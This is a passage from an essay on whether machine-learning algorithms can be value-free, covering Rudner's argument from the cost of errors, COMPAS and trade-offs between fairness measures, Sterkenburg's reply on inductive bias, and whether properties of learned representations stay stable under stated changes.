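A separate argument concerns the cost of errors. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how sure a scientist should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson applies this to a program that detects people. If it switches on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy may be acceptable. If it controls the brakes of a car, that would be far too low. Suppose the program gives a probability p that a pedestrian is in the road. Braking is the better choice when the expected harm of not braking is greater, which means when

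p > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm of braking for no reason and M is the harm of hitting someone. If M is 999 times as bad as F, the car should brake whenever p is above 0.1%. No amount of data about roads can supply the ratio between the harms.

Values also enter when a program treats groups of people differently. Johnson discusses COMPAS, which gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed over 7,000 cases and reported that the program falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Equalising such errors can make others unequal. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. If half of the first group will reoffend, 80% of the people flagged in it are flagged correctly. If a fifth of the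 second group will reoffend, only 50% are. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect program cannot equalise every kind of error at once, so someone has to decide which kind matters most.

### Epistemic reasons for a bias

A natural reply to Rudner, which Richard Jeffrey discussed in 1956, is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. COMPAS, for example, only gives a score, and a judge decides. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which carries its own risk. Defenders of the ideal respond that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is not the same as accepting it. Johnson allows that this might leave a small place for the ideal, but thinks programs restricted in this way would have very limited use. There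 is also evidence that risk scores sway judges' decisions.

Sterkenburg offers a more thorough reply to the argument from induction. He argues that the need for a bias doesn't by itself show that social values must supply it, though he does not defend value-free algorithms. The designers of the digit network had an epistemic reason for using the same weights everywhere, because they wanted accurate answers and believed this choice matched how images really are. If someone keeps asking what justifies such beliefs, there is eventually no further answer to give, as David Hume argued about all reasoning from past to future. But social values don't fill this gap, since they would have solved Hume's problem if they could justify induction.

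Sterkenburg then reaches much of Johnson's conclusion by looking at what engineers do. The obvious measure of a digit classifier's performance is its number of mistakes, but the usual training method needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, so the designers used squared error. That choice was reasonable, but neither the evidence nor the aim of accuracy required it. Engineers make many such choices for convenience or to save computing time, and it is unclear whether these count as "values" in the sense that concerns Johnson. In a task such as predicting crime, a similar choice can determine whose errors count for more.

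This account is more convincing because it explains why some algorithms raise serious ethical questions and others hardly any. If every inductive assumption were equally a matter of social values, the digit network and COMPAS would raise equally serious ethical questions.

Values can shape a representation before anyone sets a threshold, because training keeps information that reduces the chosen measure of error and may discard the rest. A network can learn to switch on office lights without recording how far away a person is or which way they are walking. If engineers later used its representation in a car, they could adjust the threshold for braking, but they couldn't recover any discarded information.

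### Stability under stated changes

Researchers can still ask the more modest question of whether a property of a representation persists under specified changes to the substrate, training medium or data. For example, the periods in number embeddings persist across model families, but in models trained only on addition, they do not persist when the base changes. Researchers can infer from this that the periods come from notation, without needing a neutral representation of numbers.

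Anyone who claims that a representation is neutral has to specify which property is supposed to stay the same, such as nearest neighbours or exact distances, and which changes the researchers tried. For example, changing only the architecture would not reveal that a network's link between robins and snow came from its training photographs.

A property that doesn't survive a change isn't necessarily an error, because networks that start from different random weights can encode the same fact correctly in different directions. A stable property can also be inaccurate. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, persists when the viewer's theory changes, and the viewer has to measure the lines to find that they are the same length.
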